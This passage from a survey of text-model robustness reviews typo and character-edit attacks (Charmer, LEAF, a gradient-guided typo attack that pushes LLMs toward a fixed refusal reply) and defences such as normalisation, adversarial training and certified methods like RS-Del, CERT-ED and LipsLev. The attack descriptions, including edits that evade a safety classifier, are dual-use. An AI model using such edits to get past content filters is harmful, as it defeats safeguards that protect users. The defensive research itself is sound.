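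The objection is much weaker against the result for the lowercase rule. In that test, the attacker still could not change outer letters or short words, yet the success rates were 98.09% and 99.22%. Most people can easily read "des perate" or "for$ce".

### Cleaning up the text first

A simpler remedy, normalising text before classifying it, might stop some of these attacks. Many systems do this, for example by removing stray symbols or converting lookalike characters to ordinary letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not report testing this, although Charmer's most common edits inserted punctuation marks and symbols.

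Some of the paper's examples suggest that deleting the symbols would undo only some of the changes. Deletion restores "for$ce" to "force". It turns "no$an", an altered form of the name "nolan", into "noan", which lacks one inner letter, a kind of typo the codes can handle. But it turns "%harming", an altered form of "charming", into "harming", and it does nothing about "ch rming". To repair split words, a program must decide which spaces are mistakes.

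Later work on other classifiers supports normalisation against known tricks. *Baszta* (2026) added a clean-up step to a Polish safety classifier. The step replaces lookalike Greek and Cyrillic letters, repairs spaced-out words, shortens repeated letters and reverses substitutions such as "0" for "o". It cut the share of changed predictions from 8.7% to 3.0% across six attacks on 520 prompts, and stopped the lookalike attack completely. The paper cautions that it tested only tricks its own program could generate, not an attacker who adapts to the defence.

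The timing of the clean-up also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, originally normalised both its training data and the texts it judged. Normalising the training data removed useful examples of altered text, so the final version trains on raw text and normalises only the texts it judges.

### Training on the worst edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues considered adversarial training more promising than correcting typos. They trained BERT on SST-2 with an objective that rewards correct answers on the original text and similar predictions on an attacked version. They trained one set of models against Charmer with one edit, and another against TextGrad, the word-substitution attack by Hou and colleagues. The table gives averages over five training runs for both sets.

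| Training | Clean accuracy | Charmer success, one edit | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Against Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| Against TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training against typos raised accuracy under one character edit, made anywhere in the text, from about 33% to about 69%. It lowered accuracy on clean text by 5.2 points, so it gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 13% of texts come from an attacker limited to one edit. It did not help against word substitutions.

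Training against word substitutions gave no protection against typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that it made BERT more vulnerable to them, but the attack success rate rose only from 64.02% to 67.34%, which is less than the standard deviation of 4.87 points between training runs. The evidence that it reduced clean accuracy is clearer. Both clean accuracy and accuracy under typos rose for about the first 400 training steps and then fell.

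Pruthi and colleagues had found almost no benefit from adversarial training, but they added misspelled reviews only in rounds. Training against Charmer searches for harmful edits throughout and also penalises changes in the prediction. Either difference could explain why it worked better.

Charmer is slow to run during training, so *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, introduced a faster method called LEAF. It tries a space in 50 random positions, picks the most harmful position, and then tries 50 random characters there. This takes 100 tests however long the text is. Attacking a batch of 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds with LEAF, 15 seconds with Charmer using one slot, and 118 seconds with Charmer using 20. A short training run with LEAF gave 59.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 60.2% for both versions of Charmer.

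They applied LEAF to CLIP, a model that gives images and captions comparable vectors. If f₀ is the original text network and f the one in training, the goal is to keep

‖f₀(x) − f(x′)‖²

small for the most harmful version x′ that the search finds of each caption x. On AG's News, this raised accuracy under one edit from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random typos gave only about half the improvement.

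LEAF also brought back a rule to preserve meaning. During training, an edit may not create a new English word, because changing "cat" to "car" changes what a caption describes. Without this rule, the network learned to ignore such differences, and CLIP's image recognition accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. With the rule, the text network became similarly robust and image recognition accuracy fell much less.

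Training on typos does not always work this well. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) added 761 altered examples to the 2,818 used to train a model that chooses among several options. Adding examples with character noise lowered the success rate of the same kind of noise by only 5.8 points, compared with a model trained with 761 unaltered copies instead. Adding examples with an inserted sentence naming one of the options almost eliminated that attack. The paper concludes that character attacks "stay largely unsolved".

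Adversarial training also gives no guarantee, since a better search may find edits that Charmer misses. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead looked for proofs of robustness, as did *CERT-ED* (2024). Such proofs cover every insertion, deletion and replacement up to a chosen Levenshtein distance, including edits to outer letters, spaces and punctuation.

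## Guarantees against insertions and deletions, 2023 to 2025

Deleting one letter shifts every letter after it. "Charming" and "chrming" are one deletion apart, but they differ in six of eight positions. Interval proofs cannot handle such shifts, and the exact checks with shared codes cover only typos inside a word. A proof that covers all of Charmer's edits has to compare texts of different lengths.

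### Voting on shortened copies

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, found a way to guarantee robustness to insertions and deletions in computer files. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who developed the interval proofs.) They adapted randomised smoothing, a technique from image recognition in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. To make each noisy copy, they only delete elements of the sequence, each independently with probability p.

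The proof also covers insertions and replacements, because deletion can turn two similar texts into the same string. For example, "charming" and "chrming" can both become "chmng". Let x be the text on which the classifier voted, μ the winning label's share of the votes, and x′ the text x with r elements replaced.

1. A copy of x loses all r of the affected elements with probability p^r, and so does a copy of x′.
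2. Without those elements the two texts are identical, so these copies are the same strings, with the same probabilities and the same votes.
3. The other copies of x make up 1 − p^r of the total. Even if all of them voted for the winning label, the copies in step 2 must supply at least μ − (1 − p^r) of its share.
4. The winning label therefore gets at least this share on x′, even if every other copy of x′ votes against it.

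The lower bound is

μ − 1 + p^r.

With two labels, the prediction cannot change while this value stays above 0.5. For μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the value is −0.05 + 0.59 = 0.54 after five edits and 0.48 after six, so the certificate covers five edits. If p is 0.5 instead, the value is already 0.45 after one edit, so the certificate covers none.

If x′ instead has r extra elements, deletion removes them all with probability p^r and leaves a copy of x, so the bound is p^r μ. If x′ lacks r elements of x, the bound is 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r. With μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, these bounds allow up to six extra elements or 21 missing ones. Replacements are the worst case, so the certificate for five edits covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements.

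For mixtures, the proof matches copies through the longest common subsequence, which is the longest string that deletions can produce from both texts. Proofs for randomised smoothing usually find the worst possible classifier exactly, but Huang, Marchant and colleagues could not do this for edit distance, so their bound may certify fewer edits than a text can withstand.

### Deletion rates and sampling error

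Even if every copy votes the same way, the bound requires p^r to be at least 0.5. The method must therefore delete at least half of the input to certify one edit, and each further edit requires a higher deletion rate. The classifier receives only the remaining text, so it needs training on shortened inputs.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested this on MalConv, a convolutional network that classifies programs as malicious or benign from their raw bytes. The table gives their results on one collection of Windows programs. The last column shows the largest number of edits the formula can certify at each deletion rate.

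| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified edits | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The medians are almost as high as the formula allows, so the votes on a typical program must have been nearly unanimous. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy was 91% for 128 edited bytes. Deletion reduced clean accuracy more on a second collection, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a rate of 99%.

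Programs are long enough to withstand losing 99.5% of their bytes. A program of 250,000 bytes would still have about 1,250, but a 38-word news story that lost words at the same rate would usually have none left.

The method also cannot calculate μ exactly, because a text of n elements has 2^n possible sets of deletions. Instead, it labels a random sample of copies and uses a lower confidence limit for μ. If 95 of 100 copies receive the winning label, the 95% confidence limit is about 0.90, and the certificate at p = 0.9 shrinks from five edits to four. With 3,800 of 4,000 copies, the limit is about 0.944 and the certificate stays at five. If the limit is too low even without edits, the method returns no answer.

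The samples are used only to estimate the vote on the text received. The inequality then extends the result to every text within r edits, including rare harmful ones that sampling altered versions could miss. The estimate can still be wrong: at a 95% confidence level, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of relying on an overestimate of μ.

### CERT-ED: deleting words from text

*CERT-ED* applied the method to text, using RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and deleting whole words. It also improved the bound for tasks with several labels. RS-Del's proof requires the winning label to keep half of the votes, whereas CERT-ED requires it only to stay ahead of the runner-up. The winner's share can fall by at most 1 − p^r and the runner-up's can rise by at most as much, so the prediction holds while

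p^r ≥ 1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two shares. If a news story's leading topic gets 45% of the votes and the next gets 15%, the right side is 0.85. At p = 0.9 this certifies one edit, while the older rule would certify none.

The table shows results at the deletion rate the paper highlights for each dataset. Each certificate uses 1,000 copies of the text to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate the votes.

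| Task | Average words | Words deleted | RoBERTa, clean | CERT-ED, clean | Median certified word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG's News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

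On AG's News, the classifier was right 93.3% of the time even though each copy kept only about eight words. Accuracy fell most on IMDB film reviews. These are as long as the emails, but a review's verdict may depend on one adjective or a "not", while an email usually contains many signs of spam.

The voting also helped in practice against DeepWordBug, the black-box typo attack. With 90% of the words deleted, accuracy under attack rose from 43.5% to 56.9% on AG's News, from 30.0% to 49.9% on IMDB and from 80.2% to 94.3% on SpamAssassin. These figures may somewhat overstate the defence's robustness, since any attack that took more than ten minutes counted as a failure.

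### What counts as one edit

A certificate for two edits means little unless the unit of editing is stated, because the same change can count as a different number of edits in different units. RS-Del measures edits in bytes or in larger chunks such as machine instructions. CERT-ED's proof allows any unit, including characters, but its experiments use words separated by spaces.

| Change | Characters | BERT's tokens | Words |
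|---|---|---|---|
| "nature" to "natuee" | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| "desperate" to "des perate" | 1 | 2 or more | 2 |
| "good" to "bad" | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The typo "natuee" counts as three token edits because it turns one token into "nat", "ue" and "e", which takes one replacement and two insertions. A certificate for two token edits would therefore not cover this single typo. Byte edits match character edits more closely, although replacing an "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter takes two byte edits.

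A certificate measured in words suits typos better because it covers any misspelling of a word, including changed first letters and punctuation marks, which the shared codes could not handle. A typical spam email in the table keeps its label if an attacker misspells any six words or puts spaces inside any three.

Certifying a classifier against word edits has a drawback, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a classifier with a certificate for one word edit must give both the same label. In sentiment analysis, that label is wrong for one of them. The problem is smaller in spam detection, where changing one word rarely turns spam into ordinary email.

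Certifying robustness to character edits by randomly deleting characters would avoid most such cases, but deleting letters damages text far more than deleting words. Certifying robustness to even one typo would mean deleting at least half of the characters, which might reduce "the movie was miserable" to "tmvi wsiral".

### AdaptDel: deleting more from longer texts

CERT-ED uses one deletion rate for a whole dataset. A rate that suits an average text removes too much from a short one and less than it could from a long one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, made the rate depend on the number of tokens n:

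rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/n).

For long texts, this keeps k tokens on average, regardless of length. If p_min is 0.9 and k is 20, a text of 200 tokens still loses 90% of them, but one of 1,000 tokens loses 98%. For replacements, the maximum number of edits the method can certify then rises from 6 to 34. Short texts stay at the minimum rate because a lower rate might certify nothing.

Insertions and deletions now change the deletion rate as well as the text. Two texts can still produce the same shortened copy, but with different probabilities, and the difference depends on how many tokens the copy keeps. The lower bound is calculated from the least favourable set of copies that could have produced the observed votes. Finding that set is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items with different weights and values to reach a target. The program then checks every combination of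 insertions, deletions and replacements for one edit, then two, and so on until the guarantee fails.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to find how many tokens to keep in each group.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, SpamAssassin emails, IMDB reviews and LUN news. Compared with earlier methods, the average number of certified edits rose by more than 50%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about two points. The gains were largest for long texts and mixed for the shorter half of the Yelp reviews.

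They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This count includes every string of words within the certified distance, drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it grows quickly with each edit. In CERT-ED's results, certificates for two, six and eight edits covered about 10^14, 10^39 and 10^55 texts, an average of six or seven orders of magnitude per edit. A gain of 30 orders therefore probably means four or five more edits. Almost all of the extra texts are nonsense that no attacker would send, but four or five more edits are still a real improvement on an earlier median of between two and six.

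### LipsLev: limiting the effect of one character

LipsLev, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, measures perturbations in character edits and needs no sampling. It bounds how much one edit can change the margin between the correct label's score and another label's. If the margin is g and one edit can change it by at most G, the correct label is safe against g/G edits, rounded down. A margin of 5 and a bound of 2 would certify two edits, since the margin could not fall below 1. With several other labels, this calculation is repeated for each, and the smallest result is the guarantee.

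To find G, the method calculates a limit for each layer and multiplies them. After the first layer, the text is a sequence of vectors, so the ordinary Levenshtein distance no longer applies. LipsLev uses an extension in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing one costs the distance between the two vectors. A network with one convolutional layer has three factors:

- **Embedding:** the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
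- **Convolution:** the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights at each position, since every character passes under each position once.
- **Output:** the size of the difference between the two labels' final weights.

During training, the network divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps G at 1 or less. Such numbers are called Lipschitz constants, hence the name.

The table shows results on the first 1,000 test stories of AG's News, for a one-layer character network with a clean accuracy of 74.80%. The alphabet contains only lowercase letters, digits and symbols, but an edit may occur anywhere.

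| Method | One edit | Two edits | Seconds per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer (upper bound) | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.32 |
| Checking every version (exact) | 62.07% | Too slow | 29.12 |
| Interval proof | 29.10% | Not possible | 31.54 |
| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.0097 |

LipsLev certified more stories than the interval proof and was about 3,000 times as fast. It did worse on film reviews, where its best certified accuracies for one edit were 18.7% on SST-2 and 31.4% on IMDB, compared with 33.9% and 61.5% for the interval proof.

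The training restricts the network severely. On SST-2, similar networks without the restriction reached 86% to 89% accuracy on a validation set, but the method certified none of their answers. With the restriction, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, compared with about 56% for always giving the more common label.

The proof also has a problem, because the published limit is too low for some insertions. For example, let "a" be 1, "b" be 0 and places outside the text count as 0. A filter subtracts the letter five places ahead from the current letter, a ReLU turns negative results into 0, and the output layer adds up the results. The three factors are 1, 2 and 1, so one edit should change the total by at most 2. But inserting a "b" in the middle of "ababaababa" gives "abababababa" and raises the total from 3 to 6, a change of 3.

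The formula accounts for the inserted letter passing under the filter, but not for the letters on either side moving apart. The error can grow with the filter's length. The filters used on AG's News covered ten characters, and in a similar example with a filter of that length, the total changes by 5, while the limit is still 2. The formula holds for replacements because they don't move the other letters.

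The 38.80% figure for one edit is still a valid lower bound on robust accuracy, because checking every version gave 62.07%. No such check confirms the 13.93% figure for two edits. It may well be a valid lower bound too, since Charmer left 46.47% of the stories correctly classified, but it remains unproven unless someone corrects the limit.

### Cost, certainty and successors

All four methods are meant to cover insertions, deletions and replacements, but they differ in what they guarantee and how much computation they need.

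| Method | One edit is | Certainty | Tested on | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del | A byte or chunk | High probability | Convolutional network for malware | Thousands |
| CERT-ED | A word | 95% per certificate | RoBERTa | 5,000 |
| AdaptDel | A token | High probability | RoBERTa | 5,000 |
| LipsLev | A character | No sampling, but a flawed limit for insertions and deletions | One-layer character network | 1 |

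For a service that filters millions of messages, 5,000 runs per message is probably too many. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduce the number of runs by weakening the guarantee. They run the full certificate on a few hundred sample texts and use the results to set a confidence threshold. For each new text, the system deletes tokens once, runs the classifier once on the remaining text, and approves the prediction if the confidence is above the threshold. Choosing the label still takes extra runs, 50 in their image experiments.

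On average, at most 5% of future texts should be ones that the system approves even though an attacker has changed the prediction. This guarantee does not apply to any particular text, and some kinds of text may have a higher error rate. On AG's News with RoBERTa, the full certificate covered 84.7% of correctly classified stories for one token edit and 75.2% for two. The check that takes less compute approved 66.3% and 43.6%.

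Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the check that needs little computation as protection against inserted tokens, but their formulas for insertions and deletions appear to be swapped. Suppose a check approves only copies that contain the word "zebra". It approves no copies of a text without that word, and the printed formula implies that insertions cannot change this. But if an attacker inserts "zebra", the word survives in 10% of copies at a deletion rate of 0.9. The results therefore seem to apply to an attacker who deletes tokens.

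No comparable method for transformers has followed LipsLev. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles: changing one character can change how a tokenizer splits a word, character-level transformers have done poorly at classification, and attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still presents LipsLev as a method for convolutional classifiers, and the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls it a first step.

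Randomised smoothing can handle much larger models because it only needs their outputs. *CluCERT* (2025) uses it to certify large language models, but its certificate covers only token replacements. It does not cover a typo that splits one token into three, because that changes the length of the sequence.

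## What typos cost large language models, 2024 to 2026

Certificates protect classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A large language model usually writes its answer as free text, often in several steps, and one misread word can cause errors in every later step. Most typos in its input also come from ordinary users, not attackers. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 14% of health-related searches contain a typo. Most recent studies therefore measure average accuracy under random typos.

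### Typos chosen to derail reasoning

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, did look for harmful misspellings. An attack on a classifier tries to raise the score of a wrong label, but an open question has countless wrong answers. They therefore used one target reply for every question: "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." Their loss is

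L = −log p(T | Q),

where p(T | Q) is the probability that the model gives the target reply T to the question Q. The attack lowers this loss by repeating three steps:

1. Use the gradient to find the words that affect the loss most.
2. Make a batch of altered questions, each with one random typo in one of these words. The typo can be a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
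3. Keep the altered question with the lowest loss and start again from it.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Gan and colleagues attacked the first two models directly. They tested the other four on the questions they had altered to mislead Mistral-7B.

| Model | No edits | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
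| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 62.8% | 57.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 87% | 86% | 84% | 81% |

One edit lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight edits lowered it to 19.2%. The edits also worked on larger models, though GPT-4 lost only 7 points, with its error rate rising from 12% to 19%. Gan and colleagues conclude that typos hardly matter to a model that understands text about as well as people do, but the attack had chosen these typos to mislead a much weaker model. Typos chosen to mislead GPT-4 might do more damage, since Charmer's edits had also lost much of their effect on other models. The two GPT models answered only 100 questions per dataset, so small differences in their scores are unreliable.

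Random typos did much less harm. With four per question, Mistral-7B scored 39.2%, Gemma-7B 40.3% and Vicuna-33B 37.4%. The Gemma and Vicuna scores are within one percentage point of those models' accuracy without typos.

The attack's most common edit was adding extra spaces. Gan and colleagues describe these as additional spaces between words, but some of their examples break up a word, such as "object ve" for "objective". They consider the edits imperceptible because the altered questions share most of their tokens with the originals, but they did not test whether people notice the edits. At least one edit produced a different word, changing the answer option "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound".

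### Typos that imitate typing

To study accidental typos, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote MulTypo, a program that imitates how people type in 12 languages. It uses the four usual kinds of edit but follows some additional rules:

- Replacement letters come from neighbouring keys on the language's own keyboard.
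- Two letters can swap only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, because such swaps happen when the hands get out of step.
- The chance that a word gets a typo is proportional to the square root of its length. In "the movie was miserable", the first typo has a 34% chance of falling in "miserable" and a 20% chance of falling in "the".
- Typos are more likely towards the middle or end of a word.
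- Numbers stay intact, whether in digits or words, so a maths problem keeps its answer.

The typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words, so a rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos looked natural. In English, they rated an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences from MulTypo as natural, compared with 4.8 from a program that ignored keyboard layout. MulTypo did better in every language except Arabic.

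Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used three sizes from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, each with and without instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. They added typos to the questions or texts but not to the instructions. The table shows scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi.

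| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (XNLI) | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 33 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 25 |
| Exam questions (MMMLU) | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 25 |
| Maths problems (MGSM) | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | About 0 |
| Translation (Flores200) | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | – |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos hurt reasoning most and XNLI least. The Qwen models' average maths score fell from about 40 without typos to about 27 at the highest typo rate, while their XNLI score barely changed at the lowest rate. But models can get some multiple-choice answers right by guessing, which limits how far those scores can fall. Between the lowest and highest typo rates, the Gemma model in the table lost 56% of its lead over guessing on XNLI and 66% on exam questions, but only 28% on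 maths, so maths was not the task typos hurt most, at least for this model.

They also tested the Qwen models on much harder maths problems from the American competition AIME. Accuracy generally fell as typos increased, but each language had only 60 problems, so one problem changes the score by 1.7 points.

Larger models were usually more robust. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score and the largest lost 3.7%. For OLMo, the loss fell from 9.5% at the smallest size to 4.3% at the largest. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle size lost 8.2%. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) likewise found that larger models kept more of their accuracy with up to 16 mistyped tokens, but still lost some.

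Instruction tuning raised scores without making the models more robust. The tuned Gemma models' maths scores fell from about 48 to about 33 at a typo rate of 40%. Adding up to three worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but left the gap between their scores on clean and misspelled text almost unchanged.

The next table shows the percentage of its score that each family lost in each language at a typo rate of 10%.

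| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Gained 2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | Gained 0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of training text and to the Latin alphabet, which is the most common alphabet in that text. This explanation fits Gemma well but not Qwen, whose performance fell more in English than in Russian. The languages were also tested on different combinations of tasks, so only large differences between them are informative. In translation, typos in the source text harmed Gemma's performance less when it translated from English than when it translated into English.

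MulTypo may be milder than real errors. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a collection of corrections from Wikipedia's edit history and with the program that ignored the keyboard. MulTypo's typos did the least harm in 12 of 15 comparisons. At a typo rate of 40%, the Gemma model in the task table scored 42.7 on maths with MulTypo's typos and 36.2 with the Wikipedia errors. At 70%, it scored 38.8 and 16.4. Part of this difference probably comes from Wikipedia edits that change a word's meaning instead of its spelling.

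### Typos in second-language English

A user who mistypes may also be writing in a second language. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both together in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. A program rewrote English prompts to imitate the grammar and word choice of beginners from eight language backgrounds, and MulTypo then added typos. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the last two columns averaged over the eight backgrounds.

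| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Second-language style | Both, 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 88.9% | 75.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% | 65.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 58.1% | 57.5% | 40.8% |

GPT-5.2 lost only 1.3 points with one typo per ten words. At the highest typo rate, it lost 5.8 points, while the two small models each lost about 19. The second-language rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score by 19.6 points. Added to the 5.8 points from typos, that makes 25.4, close to the 26.6 points it lost when both changes were present. On other tasks, the combined loss was sometimes smaller or larger than the sum.

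GPT-5.2 was much less robust on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a reply meets explicit conditions. Its success rate fell from 78.4% to 52.9% at the highest typo rate, the largest drop of the four models. A typo may damage a word that the reply has to contain, so a model can fail the check even if it understands the general request. On AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares each reply with a reference answer, GPT-5.2's score fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. That measure is rough, though, since the automated judge agreed with people on 69 of 96 sampled comparisons.

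Members of the research team compared a sample of the altered prompts with the originals and judged that the meaning and key information had survived in 88.3% of prompts at a typo rate of 10%, 76.7% at 40% and 63.3% at 70%. The second-language rewriting preserved them in 60.0% to 73.3% of prompts, depending on the background. Much of the 19.6-point loss may therefore come from missing information, not from difficulty with beginners' English. The rewriting follows fixed rules, so it may also differ from what learners write.

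GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are the most capable models in these studies, but newer models had overtaken both by late 2026. Most of the other figures come from models that are much smaller or several years old.

### When one wrong key changes a whole word

In English, one wrong key usually leaves most of the word intact, but this is not true of every writing system. Many people type Japanese in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. Typing "sanka" can produce the word for "participation", but "sanak" produces a meaningless string ending in a stray "k".

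Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, imitated five kinds of these errors. They tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions, altering about 10% of the characters or words that each kind of error could affect.

| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two Roman letters swapped before conversion | 56.2% |
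| One Roman letter replaced before conversion | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same pronunciation | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide letters and digits instead of normal ones | 61.0% |

Swaps and replacements reduced accuracy most, especially on common-sense questions, where average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 73.8% with swaps and 73.0% with replacements. Larger size did not prevent these losses. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, lost 6.5 points to swaps and 9.3 to replacements, more than the average model.

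The other three errors had almost no effect on average. Context often made up for a wrong word. One model correctly answered a question about game controllers in which "currently" had been replaced with "original sin", which sounds the same in Japanese. But these errors can occur only in certain words, and many questions may not have contained any of those words. On the common-sense questions, four models had exactly the same accuracy under all three errors as on unaltered text. With 384 questions in total, a one-point difference in a model's accuracy is only about four answers.

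Korean has a similar problem, because its letters combine into blocks that each represent a syllable. A wrong key can turn one block into another valid one or break it into loose letters. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested five kinds of typo on 35,030 exam questions, altering 5% to 25% of the syllables or removing the same share of the spaces. At the highest rate, the worst kind lowered the accuracy of EXAONE-7.8B, a Korean-English model, by 10.0 points and that of Qwen3-4B by 7.0 points. Missing spaces did little harm. Two larger models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, also lost more accuracy to typos inside syllables than to missing spaces.

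### Why some studies find models robust

Joshi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about health questions. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT (a medical version of BERT) on judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about medical notes. They added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or removed words. In 151 of 270 cases (56%), performance improved or fell by less than 5%.

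The total of 270 counts each experiment three or four times, once for each measure of performance. There were 72 separate comparisons, and 24 of them involved typos. In those 24, performance improved 4 times, stayed about the same 11 times and fell by 5% to 50% in the other 9. Typos were a milder problem than missing words, which cut performance by more than half in four comparisons.

Typos can raise a model's score without improving its understanding. One dataset classed an abstract about gallbladder cancer as a digestive disease. The model classed it as a tumour until misspellings obscured words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", which were accurate but pointed to the tumour category. It then gave the expected answer.

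In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) also concluded that large models are fairly robust. They compared the numerical representations of clean and altered texts using cosine similarity, which is 100% when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They did not test whether typos changed a model's answers. The alterations included typos, missing words and words replaced with synonyms or antonyms. The table shows the average similarity after one and five kinds of alteration.

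| Texts | OpenAI's embedding model | Llama 3 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 98% / 94% | 83% / 70% | 99% / 95% |
| Essays (BEA-19) | 98% / 91% | 50% / 32% | 98% / 91% |
| Learners' sentences (JFLEG) | 92% / 79% | 11% / 6% | 93% / 80% |

By this measure, BERT is as robust as OpenAI's model, although Pruthi and colleagues had halved BERT's accuracy with a single chosen edit. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model will still give the right answer. It can even be a bad sign when a word is replaced with its antonym, because the representation ought to change. Llama 3's low scores are equally hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues found that its similarity rose by 54% when they combined up to ten sentences into one text, so short inputs may partly explain the low scores.

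The studies that measure answers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Much of the difference between those conclusions comes from how many typos each study adds. A rate of 10% means one typo per ten words in MulTypo, but Joshi and colleagues altered 20% to 50% of the letters in each word they chose, which is two to four letters in "diabetes". Results also depend on the model and the task. GPT-5.2 looks robust on school maths but fragile on IFEval, while small models' scores drop sharply on both.

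As with classifiers, the choice of typos can matter more than their number. One chosen typo lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K by 5.1 points, compared with 4.5 points for four random typos.

### Correcting the prompt first

A large model can correct the spelling of a prompt before answering it. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) compared several defences on classification tasks with altered instructions. Having the model correct the instructions before following them worked best on average, even in its simplest form. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that repeated self-correction beat both combining several answers and training the model to represent clean and altered text similarly.

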